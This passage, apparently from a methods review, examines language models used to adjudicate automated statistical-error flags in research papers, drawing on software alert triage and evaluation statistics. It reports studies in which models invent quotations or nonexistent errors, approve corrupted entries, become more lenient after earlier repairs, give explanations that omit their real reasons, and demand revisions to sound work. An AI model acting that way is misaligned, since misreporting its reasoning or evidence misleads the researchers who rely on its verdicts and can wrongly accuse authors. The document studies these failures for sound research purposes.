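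The paper doesn't report what the second pass removed, so its wrongful dismissals can't be counted. On average, 36 of the 90 planted errors were missing from the final list. The second pass could have wrongly dismissed anywhere from none of the planted errors, if the first pass missed all 36, to 40% of them, if the first pass found all 90. Its effect on precision is also unknown. It raised precision very little if 80% of the first pass's suspicions were already correct, but by a lot if only 40% were. The researchers have published their code, so someone could rerun the planted errors and save the first pass's list before the second pass filters it.

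The checker often could not correct real errors. It proposed 207 corrections for 240 confirmed mistakes, and the researchers accepted 157. The abstract reports that 75.8% of the proposed corrections were accepted, but this amounts to 65% of the mistakes.

The model's ratings of seriousness also differed from the researchers'. The researchers rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious and the model rated 76 that way, but only 62 received that rating from both. This matters less for statcheck flags, because code can identify the gross inconsistencies.

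### Finding statements and approving wrong entries

Models seem to be fairly good at finding out whether a paper contains a certain kind of statement, which an adjudicator has to do. An AI-supported review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, describes a study in which four models searched 52 life-science papers for statements about practices such as randomisation, blinding and the choice of sample size. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was about 90% accurate when compared with three human reviewers. The correct answers depended only on what the papers said, so the models did not have to decide whether a statement explained a suspected error.

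A much less favourable result comes from a study that planted errors for a model to approve or reject. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers gave a model a table of facts that people had extracted from ten sources, and had it check the entries against the sources. They had deliberately corrupted some of the entries:

| Planted error | Wrong entries | Caught |
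|---|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 10 | 1 |
| Same objective listed for every source, wrong for seven | 7 | 0 |
| Two columns swapped, and rows swapped between sources | 40 | 0 |
| Random text inserted | 4 | 1 |

The model caught two of 61 wrong entries. For the swapped entries, it cited page numbers as the source of the misplaced data. The 61 errors are far from independent, because most are swaps and a model that missed one swapped cell would probably miss the rest. The date errors are more informative, because checking a year against a title page requires no expertise. The model had to say whether human work was correct, and it nearly always said it was.

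Smaller models can err in the other direction. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5, reported nonexistent inconsistencies in results, sample sizes and a table of counts. An adjudicator built on such a model might uphold a benign flag because of a second mismatch that it had made up.

### Judging alerts about software

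Software developers have a very similar problem on a larger scale. Static analysis programs examine source code without running it and report possible bugs. Many of the alerts are false alarms, because the program can't detect that another part of the code prevents the problem. Someone has to read the surrounding code to decide whether the bug is real, much as a reader of a paper decides whether a footnote explains a statcheck flag.

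Klieber and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested models on this task using three collections of programs. Juliet contains short programs written to include known kinds of flaws, SV-COMP comes from an annual competition for software-verification tools, and FormAI contains programs written by a language model. The researchers used two methods to reduce mistakes.

The first is a consistency check, which runs the model several times on the same alert and tests whether the verdicts agree. Suppose a single run wrongly dismisses 10% of real errors, at random. Three independent runs would then all dismiss a given real error only 0.1% of the time, so dismissing an alert only when all three runs dismiss it would prevent nearly all wrongful dismissals. It would also dismiss fewer false alarms. If each run independently dismisses 95% of false alarms, all three would dismiss 86% of them, and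 people would have to check the rest.

In the second method, the model compares the reasoning from several runs and then chooses a verdict. This can help when most runs make the same mistake. In the earlier example of the two memory studies, two runs might dismiss the flag on Study 2 because the paper mentions a one-tailed test, while a third notes that the test belonged to Study 1. A majority vote would dismiss the flag. A model that reads all three explanations could identify the third as the only one that addresses which study the disclosure covers.

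With these methods, o4-mini and two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, reached a recall (equivalent to an adjudicator's sensitivity) of at least 98% and a specificity of at least 94.8% on every collection. The consistency check alone was enough on Juliet and SV-COMP, but the FormAI figures required both methods. Klieber and colleagues count a real bug as caught if the tool marks it for either repair or manual attention, so the model itself may have correctly identified fewer than 98% of the bugs.

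The Juliet programs have been public for years, so the models may have learned them during training. Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details from the programs and asked o4-mini to reconstruct which test case each one had been, which it often could. Their "flipped-verdict" experiment suggests that o4-mini reasons about the programs rather than merely reciting memorized verdicts, but it could not rule out overfitting. They therefore base their claims mainly on FormAI, which they scored against their own unpublished verdicts. In a few cases, the model's explanation persuaded them that their original verdict was wrong.

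Some of the evidence didn't depend on the model's opinion. For some alerts, the model wrote a small program intended to trigger the suspected flaw. A separate check decided whether the program worked, so a wrong proposal did little harm. The check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm, which made a program that passed strong evidence of a real bug.

Results from industry are similar. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) covers 433 alerts from advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent, of which 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. Developers there needed 10 to 20 minutes to inspect each alert. Combining a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms with high recall. The alerts came from a working product rather than artificial test programs, but they covered only three types of bug.

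*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recounts two findings on earlier systems, and both fit what the studies of papers suggest. Giving the model precise and complete context significantly improved its classification of alerts. In a comparison of ten models, those trained to reason step by step did better than the rest.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that evaluations of adjudicator systems score only the end result and do not isolate how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence. Reported accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model with high recall examined each alert carefully or tends to believe whatever the analysis program reports. The same paper cites work in which general coding agents filtered out most false alarms but risked suppressing real vulnerabilities too.

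### What carries over from software to papers

The methods are more likely to apply in other settings than the percentages are. Repeated runs are cheap and should catch slips that vary from one run to the next, such as a misread sign. But if a PDF conversion has dropped a decimal point or the supplement is missing, every run will use the same faulty material, and the verdicts may agree perfectly without revealing the mistake.

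If Klieber and colleagues' minimum figures did hold for papers, the results would still depend on the mix of flags. The table applies a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 94.8% to three sets of statcheck flags that people have judged:

| Flags | Real errors | Benign or false | Upheld flags that are real errors | Dismissals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| statcheck's validity study | 34 | 26 | 96% | 3% |
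| Schmidt's two articles | 5 | 30 | 76% | 0.4% |
| Groß's cyber security papers | 29 | 5 | 99% | 11% |

In Groß's field almost every flag is a real error, so even a very accurate adjudicator would be wrong in about one in nine of its dismissals. For articles like Schmidt's, about a quarter of the flags it upheld would not be real errors. These figures are calculated from accuracy rates measured on other tasks, and there are several reasons to expect lower accuracy on papers.

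A program's source code usually contains everything that determines what the program does. Klieber and colleagues note that a model can request a missing definition and a driver program can supply it. A paper leaves out much of what the researchers did. Details such as which tests were one-tailed may be in a supplement that no longer exists, or the researchers may never have written them down. Programming languages also have exact rules, whereas papers contain phrases that readers can interpret differently, such as "where necessary" in a sentence about corrections.

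Independent evidence also works differently for statistical flags than for software alerts. A triggering program confirms that an alert is real, but recalculation can only support or rule out a particular innocent explanation for a flag. The closest equivalent to running the program is repeating the analysis on the study's data, which is possible only if the authors have shared them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a software research paper, argues that models should not judge warnings at all. In its system, EVIDENT, the model only reconstructs the piece of code and the surroundings that an analysis program needs. Separate checks test whether the reconstruction could have left out the suspected error. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the reconstruction passes these checks and the analysis program rules the error out, and it keeps all unresolved warnings.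 This stricter division of labour would suit checking papers quite well. Recalculation divides the work on a statcheck flag in a similar way, but someone still has to judge whether the disclosure covers the flagged test, because no formula can determine what a sentence refers to.

Memorisation could distort a trial on papers too. Statcheck reports on PubPeer and journal corrections are public, so they may be in a model's training data, and the model could repeat their outcomes without finding anything in the paper. Using recent articles, newly planted errors or unpublished human verdicts would avoid this.

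## How adjudicators explain real errors away

A model that wrongly dismisses a flag usually gives a reason, which can sound convincing. The memory paper illustrates four ways such a reason can be bad. Its Study 2 reports t(58) = 1.80, p = .039 for the effect of music on recall. The flag marks a real error, because the authors had no directional hypothesis to justify a one-tailed test.

| Failure | What the model writes when it dismisses the flag | What is wrong |
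|---|---|---|
| Invented disclosure | The methods section states, "All tests were one-tailed" | The paper contains no such sentence |
| Misapplied disclosure | The authors state that they used a one-tailed test | The sentence is about Study 1 |
| Unstated reason | The authors probably expected music to harm recall and tested only for that | The paper never mentions this expectation |
| False disclosure | A footnote says the authors had predicted that music would harm recall | The authors made up the prediction after seeing the result |

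Halving the p-value gives the printed number every time, so recalculation cannot reveal any of these mistakes. Researchers do not seem to have published counts of them for statcheck or GRIM flags, but they have measured similar failures on related tasks.

### Invented disclosures

The best recent models rarely invent a quotation when they have the source text. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) gave six models veterinary research articles and had them support each claim with excerpts. Text matching found 93.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts word for word on the cited lines, but only 41.5% of Mistral Small's. Many of the excerpts that didn't match differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases. Fabricated excerpts made up less than 1% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and more than 14% of those from Mistral Small. The lowest rates are approximate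 because Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the mismatches, and it agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 checked cases.

These models had relevant articles to quote from, but an adjudicator looking at a real error often has no disclosure to quote, so it may be more likely to invent one.

Tables seem to cause more trouble than prose. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from climate papers and the passages supporting them. Between 6.1% and 7.7% of the passages did not match the converted text, depending on how close a match the researchers required. The rate was 0.6% to 1.4% in a narrower count that apparently left out tables and figures. Some of the difference may come from scrambled tables rather than passages the model invented.

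A quotation can also fail to match for technical reasons. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports an automatic check of about 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, which found 90.12% word for word in the source text. Some of the rest came from a part of the database that the check did not search, and others failed because the database stored quotation marks differently. An adjudicator should therefore treat an unmatched quotation as unverified, which is enough to block a dismissal but doesn't prove that the model made up the quotation.

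### Disclosures about a different test

Statcheck's keyword rule doesn't check which test a keyword describes, and it excused five real errors in the validity study. A language model can make the same mistake even when it quotes the paper accurately, because the quoted passage may be about a different test.

*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about research papers only with exact passages from them. The system cannot invent a quotation, but it can choose the wrong one. The researchers compared its choices with passages that experts had marked, using F1, a score that falls when a program selects irrelevant words or misses relevant ones. The best program scored 53.6 out of 100 and the best language model 48.7. This scoring is strict, because a passage that starts a sentence too early loses points, but the scores are still too far below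 100 to ignore.

Models also tend to accept a quotation as support for a claim more readily than people do. Kartáč and colleagues had veterinary experts and several models judge whether excerpts supported 4,986 claims. The experts were generally stricter, and the worst models were far too lenient. Correlations between the models' judgements and the experts' ranged from about 0.40 to 0.78. An adjudicator as lenient as the worst models might accept any sentence about one-tailed tests as an explanation for the flag in Study 2.

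### Reasons the paper never states

The obvious question to ask a model, "Is there an innocent explanation?", invites it to supply a reason of its own. One-tailed tests, corrections and exclusions are all common, and a model with some statistical knowledge can almost always suggest one that would fit. It can then truthfully answer "yes, possibly" even when the paper contains no disclosure. The question also implies that an explanation exists. It would be better to ask whether the paper describes the test as one-tailed, and to have the model quote the sentence or answer "none".

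*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) measured how hints of this kind affect proofreading. Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven known errors. Some prompts stated a false number of errors, either two too many or two too few. The two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one, a difference of four in the prompt. The counts from the two Gemini models barely changed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones, including four for nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

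With a milder prompt, which stated only that the passage contained errors, two of the six models reported about 0.6 more errors per passage, and the other four showed no clear effect. This prompt is closer to "Is there an innocent explanation?", so that question may do less damage than a demand such as "Name the procedure that explains this mismatch", which doesn't allow the answer "none".

Even without such pressure, models can report a statement that isn't there. The study of 52 life-science papers that PREreview describes is *Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment*, by Kniffert, Kathoefer and colleagues. They refined the prompts on 37 papers and validated them on the other 15. Overall accuracy was about 90%, slightly above a single human reviewer's 86%, but it ranged from 40% to 100% across the ten research practices the models looked for.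 The models made more mistakes when a paper did not report a practice, which the researchers call an "affirmative bias". Their abstract doesn't give a separate error rate for those cases.

An adjudicator makes the equivalent mistake when it reports a disclosure that the paper doesn't contain and so wrongly dismisses a real error. Overall accuracy can hide this mistake when most papers do report the practice. PREreview also criticises the study for apparently mixing the 37 development papers with the validation papers in one of its main figures, which could make the models look more accurate than they are on new papers.

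A model may dismiss a flag for one reason and report another, so asking it to explain itself afterwards is a poor way to catch an unstated reason. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which text a teenager had written and then explained their reasoning once they had the answer. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Yet in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models used hidden hints to reach an answer but left them out of their explanations.

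### False disclosures

Authors can write a false disclosure by mistake or to excuse a result. Suppose they ran a two-tailed test, got p = .077, then reported half that value and described the test as one-tailed. The reported value will fit the description because they chose the description to make it fit. The quoted disclosure is in the paper and refers to the right test, so only other evidence can show that it is false, such as a preregistration of a two-tailed test, an earlier version of the paper, or a sentence in the introduction describing the effect as an open question. Without such evidence, the adjudicator will normally have to dismiss the flag and should record that the dismissal depends on the authors' word.

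The nearest evidence on how easily such statements persuade models comes from questions about images. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether proposed answers to questions about charts, medical scans and other pictures were correct. The models judged each answer with and without an explanation that another model had written to support it. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 29.7% when there was an ordinary one. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques were no more effective than ordinary ones.

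The explanation had to support the specific answer. Generic text with no relevant content made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much more likely to. This suggests that models can detect when an explanation is clearly unrelated. A disclosure from the wrong study in the same paper is a subtler mismatch, because it uses the same vocabulary and may describe the same kind of test.

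The effect varied widely. The eight openly available models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more. However, Luna became more accepting on a second set of images. The same risk arises when one model explains a flag and another checks the explanation, because the checker reads a plausible case for dismissing the flag before it examines the paper.

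An author's confidence or authority seems less likely than a specific reason to make a model excuse an error. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, wrote ten excerpts from the methods sections of clinical studies, each with one major flaw, plus a corrected version of each. They had OpenAI and Anthropic models review all 20 under seven framings, in some of which the user expressed great confidence in the methods or appealed to authority. The models judged a flawed excerpt sound in only three of 2,100 responses. Confidence and appeals to authority did not lead the models to approve flawed methods. If anything, the models recommended major revisions to sound excerpts more often under those framings, although the overall effect of framing was not statistically significant.

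This is only partly reassuring. The 2,100 responses concern just ten flaws, all serious, and the study is a preprint that has not passed peer review. The researchers varied how users presented the excerpts, but not whether the excerpts contained a false excuse for the flaw. A wrong p-value is harder to catch when a footnote neatly explains it.

### Separating ability from leniency

A model that dismisses more real errors may have become worse at recognising them, or it may now require stronger evidence to uphold any flag. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes the two.

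Suppose an adjudicator scores every flag by how much it looks like a real error and upholds those above some threshold. Real errors tend to score higher than benign discrepancies, but the two sets of scores overlap. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means the adjudicator is better at telling real errors from benign discrepancies. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. The adjudicator is reluctant to uphold flags when c is positive and upholds them readily when c is negative.

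Both can be calculated from the share of real errors upheld, H, and the share of benign flags upheld, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.90) is 1.28 and z(.30) is −0.52. The formulas assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Three invented adjudicators illustrate the difference:

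| Adjudicator | Real errors upheld | Benign flags upheld | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Lenient | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| More discerning | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The strict and lenient adjudicators are equally good at telling real errors from false alarms. The lenient one makes fewer false accusations, 10% rather than 30%, but whether it makes fewer wrong verdicts overall depends on how many of the flags are real errors. On Schmidt's two articles, with five real errors and 30 false alarms, the strict adjudicator would make about 9.5 wrong verdicts and the lenient one 4.5. On Groß's cyber security papers, with 29 real errors and five false alarms, the strict one would make about 4.4 and the lenient one 9.2.

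Using the same analysis on the image study, Cai and colleagues found that the explanations moved the models' threshold towards acceptance by about 0.4 on average, with no clear change in d′. The models accepted more wrong answers but also more correct ones, so their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden most of the change.

### How an earlier repair changes the threshold

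A model's threshold can also move because of what it did earlier in the same conversation. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three openly available models check step-by-step solutions to math problems. Before some of the checks, the conversation already contained an audit of a different problem and then a corrected solution, both written by the same model. In the comparison condition, it contained a task of about the same length in which the model paraphrased a problem.

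The earlier audit and repair reduced false alarms (reports of an error in a correct solution) by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The researchers tested each model with five wordings of the request, and false alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording.

To test whether the models had become more accurate or just more lenient, the researchers also gave them 929 solutions that contained errors. The criterion (c) moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the change remained statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple testing. The change in d′ was not significant in any combination. A small improvement in d′ is still possible, because most of the estimates were slightly positive and the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for c.

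Ministral-3-14B shows this pattern. With the first wording and no earlier conversation, it detected 96.9% of faulty solutions but also reported errors in 69.1% of correct ones. After an audit and repair, these rates fell to 95.7% and 62.6%. By the formulas above, c rose from about −1.18 to −1.02, while d′ barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40.

Greater leniency did little harm here because most of the false alarms had no merit. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's and judged 41 (82%) to be wrong, eight to be defensible on a stricter reading, and one to be a sign of a mistake in the reference verdict. In one false alarm, the model described a multiplication as correct but flagged the "unit isolation". The average of accuracy on correct and faulty solutions rose in all 15 combinations, although the increase was significant in only six.

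The same shift could be harmful with a different mix of cases. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, detection of faulty solutions fell by 1.6 points while false alarms fell by 3.5. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this trade is worthwhile only when real errors are less than about 2.2 times as common as benign cases. In Groß's papers, real errors were almost six times as common. The earlier repair also did not clearly raise average accuracy when the researchers let the two Qwen models reason before answering. The false alarm rate was then only about 6% without the repair, which cut it by just over one point.

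It is unclear why the earlier repair has this effect. Ministral became even more lenient when the earlier audit had found and fixed a real mistake, whereas a model that merely repeated its last verdict should report more errors after finding one. The effect also does not hold for every model. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models whose false-alarm rates did not change with instructions to be strict or lenient, and one of these raised slightly more false alarms after a repair.

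Checking a mathematical solution also differs from judging a statistical flag, because the model doesn't have to search a paper for a disclosure. The study is still a reason to be cautious about programs that send all of a paper's flags through one conversation and ask for a corrected number after each upheld flag, because the verdict on the tenth flag might depend on the first nine. Starting a new conversation for every flag avoids this and costs little.

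### The cost of upholding benign flags

An adjudicator could easily avoid most of these failures by upholding nearly every flag, but this would harm authors who did nothing wrong. Schmidt's complaint that statcheck penalises authors for using a sphericity correction would apply equally to an adjudicator that upholds such flags. A language model may make matters worse by adding a fluent explanation of why the authors are wrong, which readers may trust more than the output of a simple program.

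Models already tend to find fault with sound work. In Furtmann and Gerard's study, Anthropic's models recommended major revisions to 14.5% of the corrected excerpts and OpenAI's to 48.8%. The rates were substantially higher in the companies' consumer products than through the programming interface. If an adjudicator upheld benign flags at these two rates, about four or 15 of Schmidt's 30 false alarms would be upheld, alongside at most five real errors, so false accusations could easily outnumber correct ones. This is only an illustration, since reviewing methods is a different task.

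Strict instructions can therefore raise the share of real errors upheld without improving the model's judgement, and their effect is hard to predict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tried an opposite prompt, which told the models that errors were rare and that critics punish false reports more than missed errors. It reduced false alarms by 13.9 points in one model and 4.1 in another, but had no clear effect on the third.

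### Remedies

Requiring a verbatim quotation is the best-supported remedy for invented disclosures. It also blocks most unstated reasons, because the model has nothing to quote. It doesn't prevent misapplied or false disclosures, and the quoted text may itself contain errors. In a check of 60 records from *TASCopilot* (2026), a system that extracts facts from physics papers, a reviewer found a quotation in which the conversion software had turned a decimal point into a colon. Searching the same converted text for that quotation would still have found a match.

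A model can explain away a real error by citing a disclosure that applies to a different analysis. To guard against this, the model can argue each side in a separate conversation. In one, it looks for a disclosure that explains the flag. In the other, it receives the same passages and argues that the flag marks a real error. For example, if the flagged result is in Study 2 but the disclosed one-tailed test belongs to Study 1, it could point that out. A final query then compares the two arguments.

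No one seems to have tested this on statistical flags. The closest result is from software alerts, where Klieber and colleagues had a model compare the reasoning from several runs before choosing a verdict, as part of a system that performed well. The image study gives a reason to expect some benefit, because a one-sided explanation pushed models towards accepting the answer it supported. But the argument for an error is one-sided too. If it merely sounds plausible, it may move the threshold back without improving d′, and the model will call more benign flags errors. It helps the model distinguish real errors from benign flags only if it adds evidence the other argument left out, so both arguments should have to include quotes from the paper.

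Simpler prompts have given mixed results. Cai and colleagues told models either to judge conservatively or to answer the question themselves before judging the proposed answer. The first prompt increased rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and the second by 13%. But the results varied by model. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points for one model and lowered it by one point for another. Developers of an adjudicator would need to test such prompts on the model they intend to use.

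Adjudicators, including human ones, need an "unresolved" verdict for cases the evidence can't settle. For *TASCopilot*, a reviewer tried to match 48 papers to the experiments behind them, choosing from five candidates for each. The reviewer found a match for 12 papers, ruled out all five candidates for 24, and could not decide on the other 12. Without an unresolved verdict, a quarter of the reviewer's verdicts would have been guesses.

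In signal detection terms, the adjudicator uses two thresholds. It upholds flags above the higher one, dismisses those below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person. Given 100 real errors and 100 benign discrepancies, the strict and lenient adjudicators above would each give 40 wrong verdicts. An adjudicator that uses both their thresholds upholds 70 real errors and 10 benign discrepancies, dismisses 10 real errors and 70 benign discrepancies, and leaves 40 flags for a person. That halves the wrong verdicts to 20, but settling the 40 unresolved flags means reading the context in 40 papers if each flag comes from a different one.

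## Measuring an adjudicator against human judgement

Researchers have to compare an adjudicator's verdicts with human verdicts on the same flags to find out how often it explains away real errors. The result depends heavily on which flags people check and whether they know the model's verdicts.

### Choosing the flags

Suppose a collection of papers has 1,000 flags, and in 60 of them the printed p-value is about half the recomputed one, which suggests a one-tailed test. A random sample of 200 flags would contain only about 12 of these, too few to measure how well the adjudicator handles them. Researchers can instead check 50 of the 60 and 150 of the other 940. When they combine the results, each of the 50 stands for 1.2 flags in the collection and each of the 150 stands for about 6.3.

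The cause of a flag is unknown until someone has judged it, so the groups must be based on features that a program can detect beforehand, such as whether the printed p-value is above or below the recomputed one. Other useful groups are p-values printed as .000, impossible means, and gross versus minor inconsistencies.

The sample should also cover many articles, because an author who prints corrected p-values beside uncorrected degrees of freedom usually does so throughout a paper. If 100 flags come from 20 articles with five each, and outcomes within an article correlate at .5, the sample holds only as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × .5), or about 33, independent flags. Taking one or two flags from each article avoids most of this loss.

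### Two independent human verdicts

Two people should judge each flag separately, using the same documents as the model, so that the model isn't marked down for missing an explanation in a supplement it wasn't given. Before they start, the judges need written rules for borderline cases such as p-values printed as .000.

Neither judge should see the model's verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions did not save time, but people felt more confident with them and adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used the assisted labels to score the models, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

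Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people given suggestions failed the basic comprehension questions no more often than people without them. Although the task was more subjective than checking a p-value, deciding whether "where necessary" covers a particular test also requires interpretation, and a fluent explanation from the model could easily sway the person deciding.

A model's answer can still be useful after the judges have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded theirs. The model had sometimes used evidence that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that some food "doesn't look vegetarian". In a study of flags, the judges could look at the model's quotation after giving their first verdicts, in case they missed a footnote. The researchers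 should keep both sets of verdicts so that readers can tell how much the model's answer changed the reference.

A third person settles the flags on which the two judges disagree, also without knowing the model's verdict. The study should report how often the first two agreed before this step. Suppose they judge 200 flags, both uphold 110, both dismiss 60, and they split on the other 30, with each judge upholding 15 of those. They agree on 85% of the flags. But each upholds 62.5% of all flags, so they would agree on .625² + .375², or 53%, even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

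κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (.85 − .53)/(1 − .53), or about .68 out of a possible 1. A study should also report κ separately for each group of flags. If the judges agree on nearly all mistyped numbers but disagree on half the sphericity corrections, a model's score on the corrections means little.

### When the documents do not settle the question

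The human judges need a "cannot be determined" option, just as the model needs "unresolved". The paper in an earlier example says "We used one-tailed tests for directional hypotheses" but never states whether Study 2 had a directional hypothesis. If the form offers only "uphold" and "dismiss", the judges have to guess about such a paper, and the study then scores the model on whether it matches their guesses.

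Suppose 20 of 100 flags cannot be settled, and the judges, forced to choose, uphold 18 of them. Two models each give the right verdict on 72 of the other 80. Model A upholds all 20 unsettled flags, and Model B leaves them unresolved. With forced verdicts, A scores 90 out of 100 and B scores 72. If the judges can answer "cannot be determined", A scores 72 and B scores 92.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found a similar reversal when five commercial models rated whether online comments were toxic. The model that scored best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating. They recommend either adding a "maybe" option or letting people select every answer they consider reasonable. They also distinguish three reasons human ratings differ: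 people interpret the item differently, their attention lapses, or the form makes them pick one of two answers they find equally reasonable. A third judge can correct lapses of attention but should not force a firm verdict on an item that is truly ambiguous.

Judges can settle some of these cases with the study's raw data. If the data reproduce the printed test statistic and give a two-tailed p-value of .077, the printed .039 is either a one-tailed value or a mistake. But the data can't show when the authors decided on a one-tailed test, so the judges would still need a dated plan or the authors' account. The account is weaker evidence than a plan because the authors have an interest in the outcome.

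Most authors don't share their data when asked. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) used the results of a data request covering 394 papers published in 2012, which produced data for 38% of them. An earlier request covering papers from 2004 produced data for 27%. Researchers who get data for only some flags have to judge the rest by a different standard of evidence, which can distort the scores. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for patients with positive results than for those with negative results makes a medical test look better than it is. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that with other combinations of reference tests, the bias can go either way.

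Researchers should therefore request data for both upheld and dismissed flags. They should report one score against the verdicts based on documents, which measures how well the model reads. They should also report a score against the verdicts based on data, which measures how often the model is right about what the authors did, including when the paper itself is misleading.

### Checking the dismissed flags

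It is tempting to check only the flags that the model upholds, because those are the ones that lead to accusations. Suppose a model judges 1,000 flags, upholds 600 and dismisses 400. People check 100 from each group, chosen at random, and find 90 real errors among the upheld flags and 15 among the dismissed ones. Scaling up gives estimates for the whole collection:

| | Real errors | Benign discrepancies | Total |
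|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Dismissed | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The model's sensitivity is 540/600, or 90%, and its specificity is 340/400, or 85%. If people had checked only the upheld flags, they would have found a precision of 90% but missed the 60 real errors that the model dismissed. The results need scaling because the samples of upheld and dismissed flags are the same size but represent groups of different sizes. Adding up the 200 checks without scaling would give a sensitivity of 90/105, or 86%, and a specificity of 85/95, or 89%.

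Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. But if they are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the sensitivity is only 67/117, or 57%.

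The 40 people may not be typical, since doctors probably had some other reason to suspect cancer in them. Researchers who study flags can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the dismissed flags. If they check only the dismissals that look suspicious, they will find more mistakes but won't be able to use them to estimate the total number among all dismissals.

The bias is common even where researchers know about it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Studies of statcheck have a similar gap. Claesen and colleagues checked every statcheck flag in their sample of papers by hand and removed 40 false positives, which left 337 errors, 44 of them gross inconsistencies. That implies a precision of 89% overall but only 76% for gross inconsistencies, because 14 of the false positives had been flagged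 as gross. They did not check the results that statcheck had passed, so its sensitivity can't be estimated from these counts.

The number of wrongful dismissals is the least certain part of the estimate. Finding 15 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 23%, or 37 to 93 of the 400 dismissed flags, so the model's sensitivity could be between about 85% and 94%.

Even if a sample contains no wrongful dismissals, there may be some among the other dismissed flags. If 3% of dismissals were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time, since .97¹⁰⁰ is .048. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3%, or 12 of the 400 dismissed flags. The exact limit is lower, at 10, because the sample includes a quarter of the 400. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of flags checked, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 checks.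 If the 100 flags came from 20 articles and carried only as much information as 33 independent flags, the limit would be about 9%.

Statistical corrections can't make up for a small sample. The full title of the study with the cancer example states that methods for correcting verification bias are inadequate when there are few false negatives, the medical equivalent of wrongful dismissals.

Unresolved flags need a sample of their own. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which concerns a test for breast cancer, adds a third row to the usual table for results that are merely suspect. The same can be done for an adjudicator. Suppose that, of 1,000 flags, a model upholds 500, dismisses 380 and leaves 120 unresolved, and that checks of a sample from each group give these estimates:

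| | Real errors | Benign discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 480 | 20 |
| Dismissed | 38 | 342 |
| Unresolved | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 578 | 422 |

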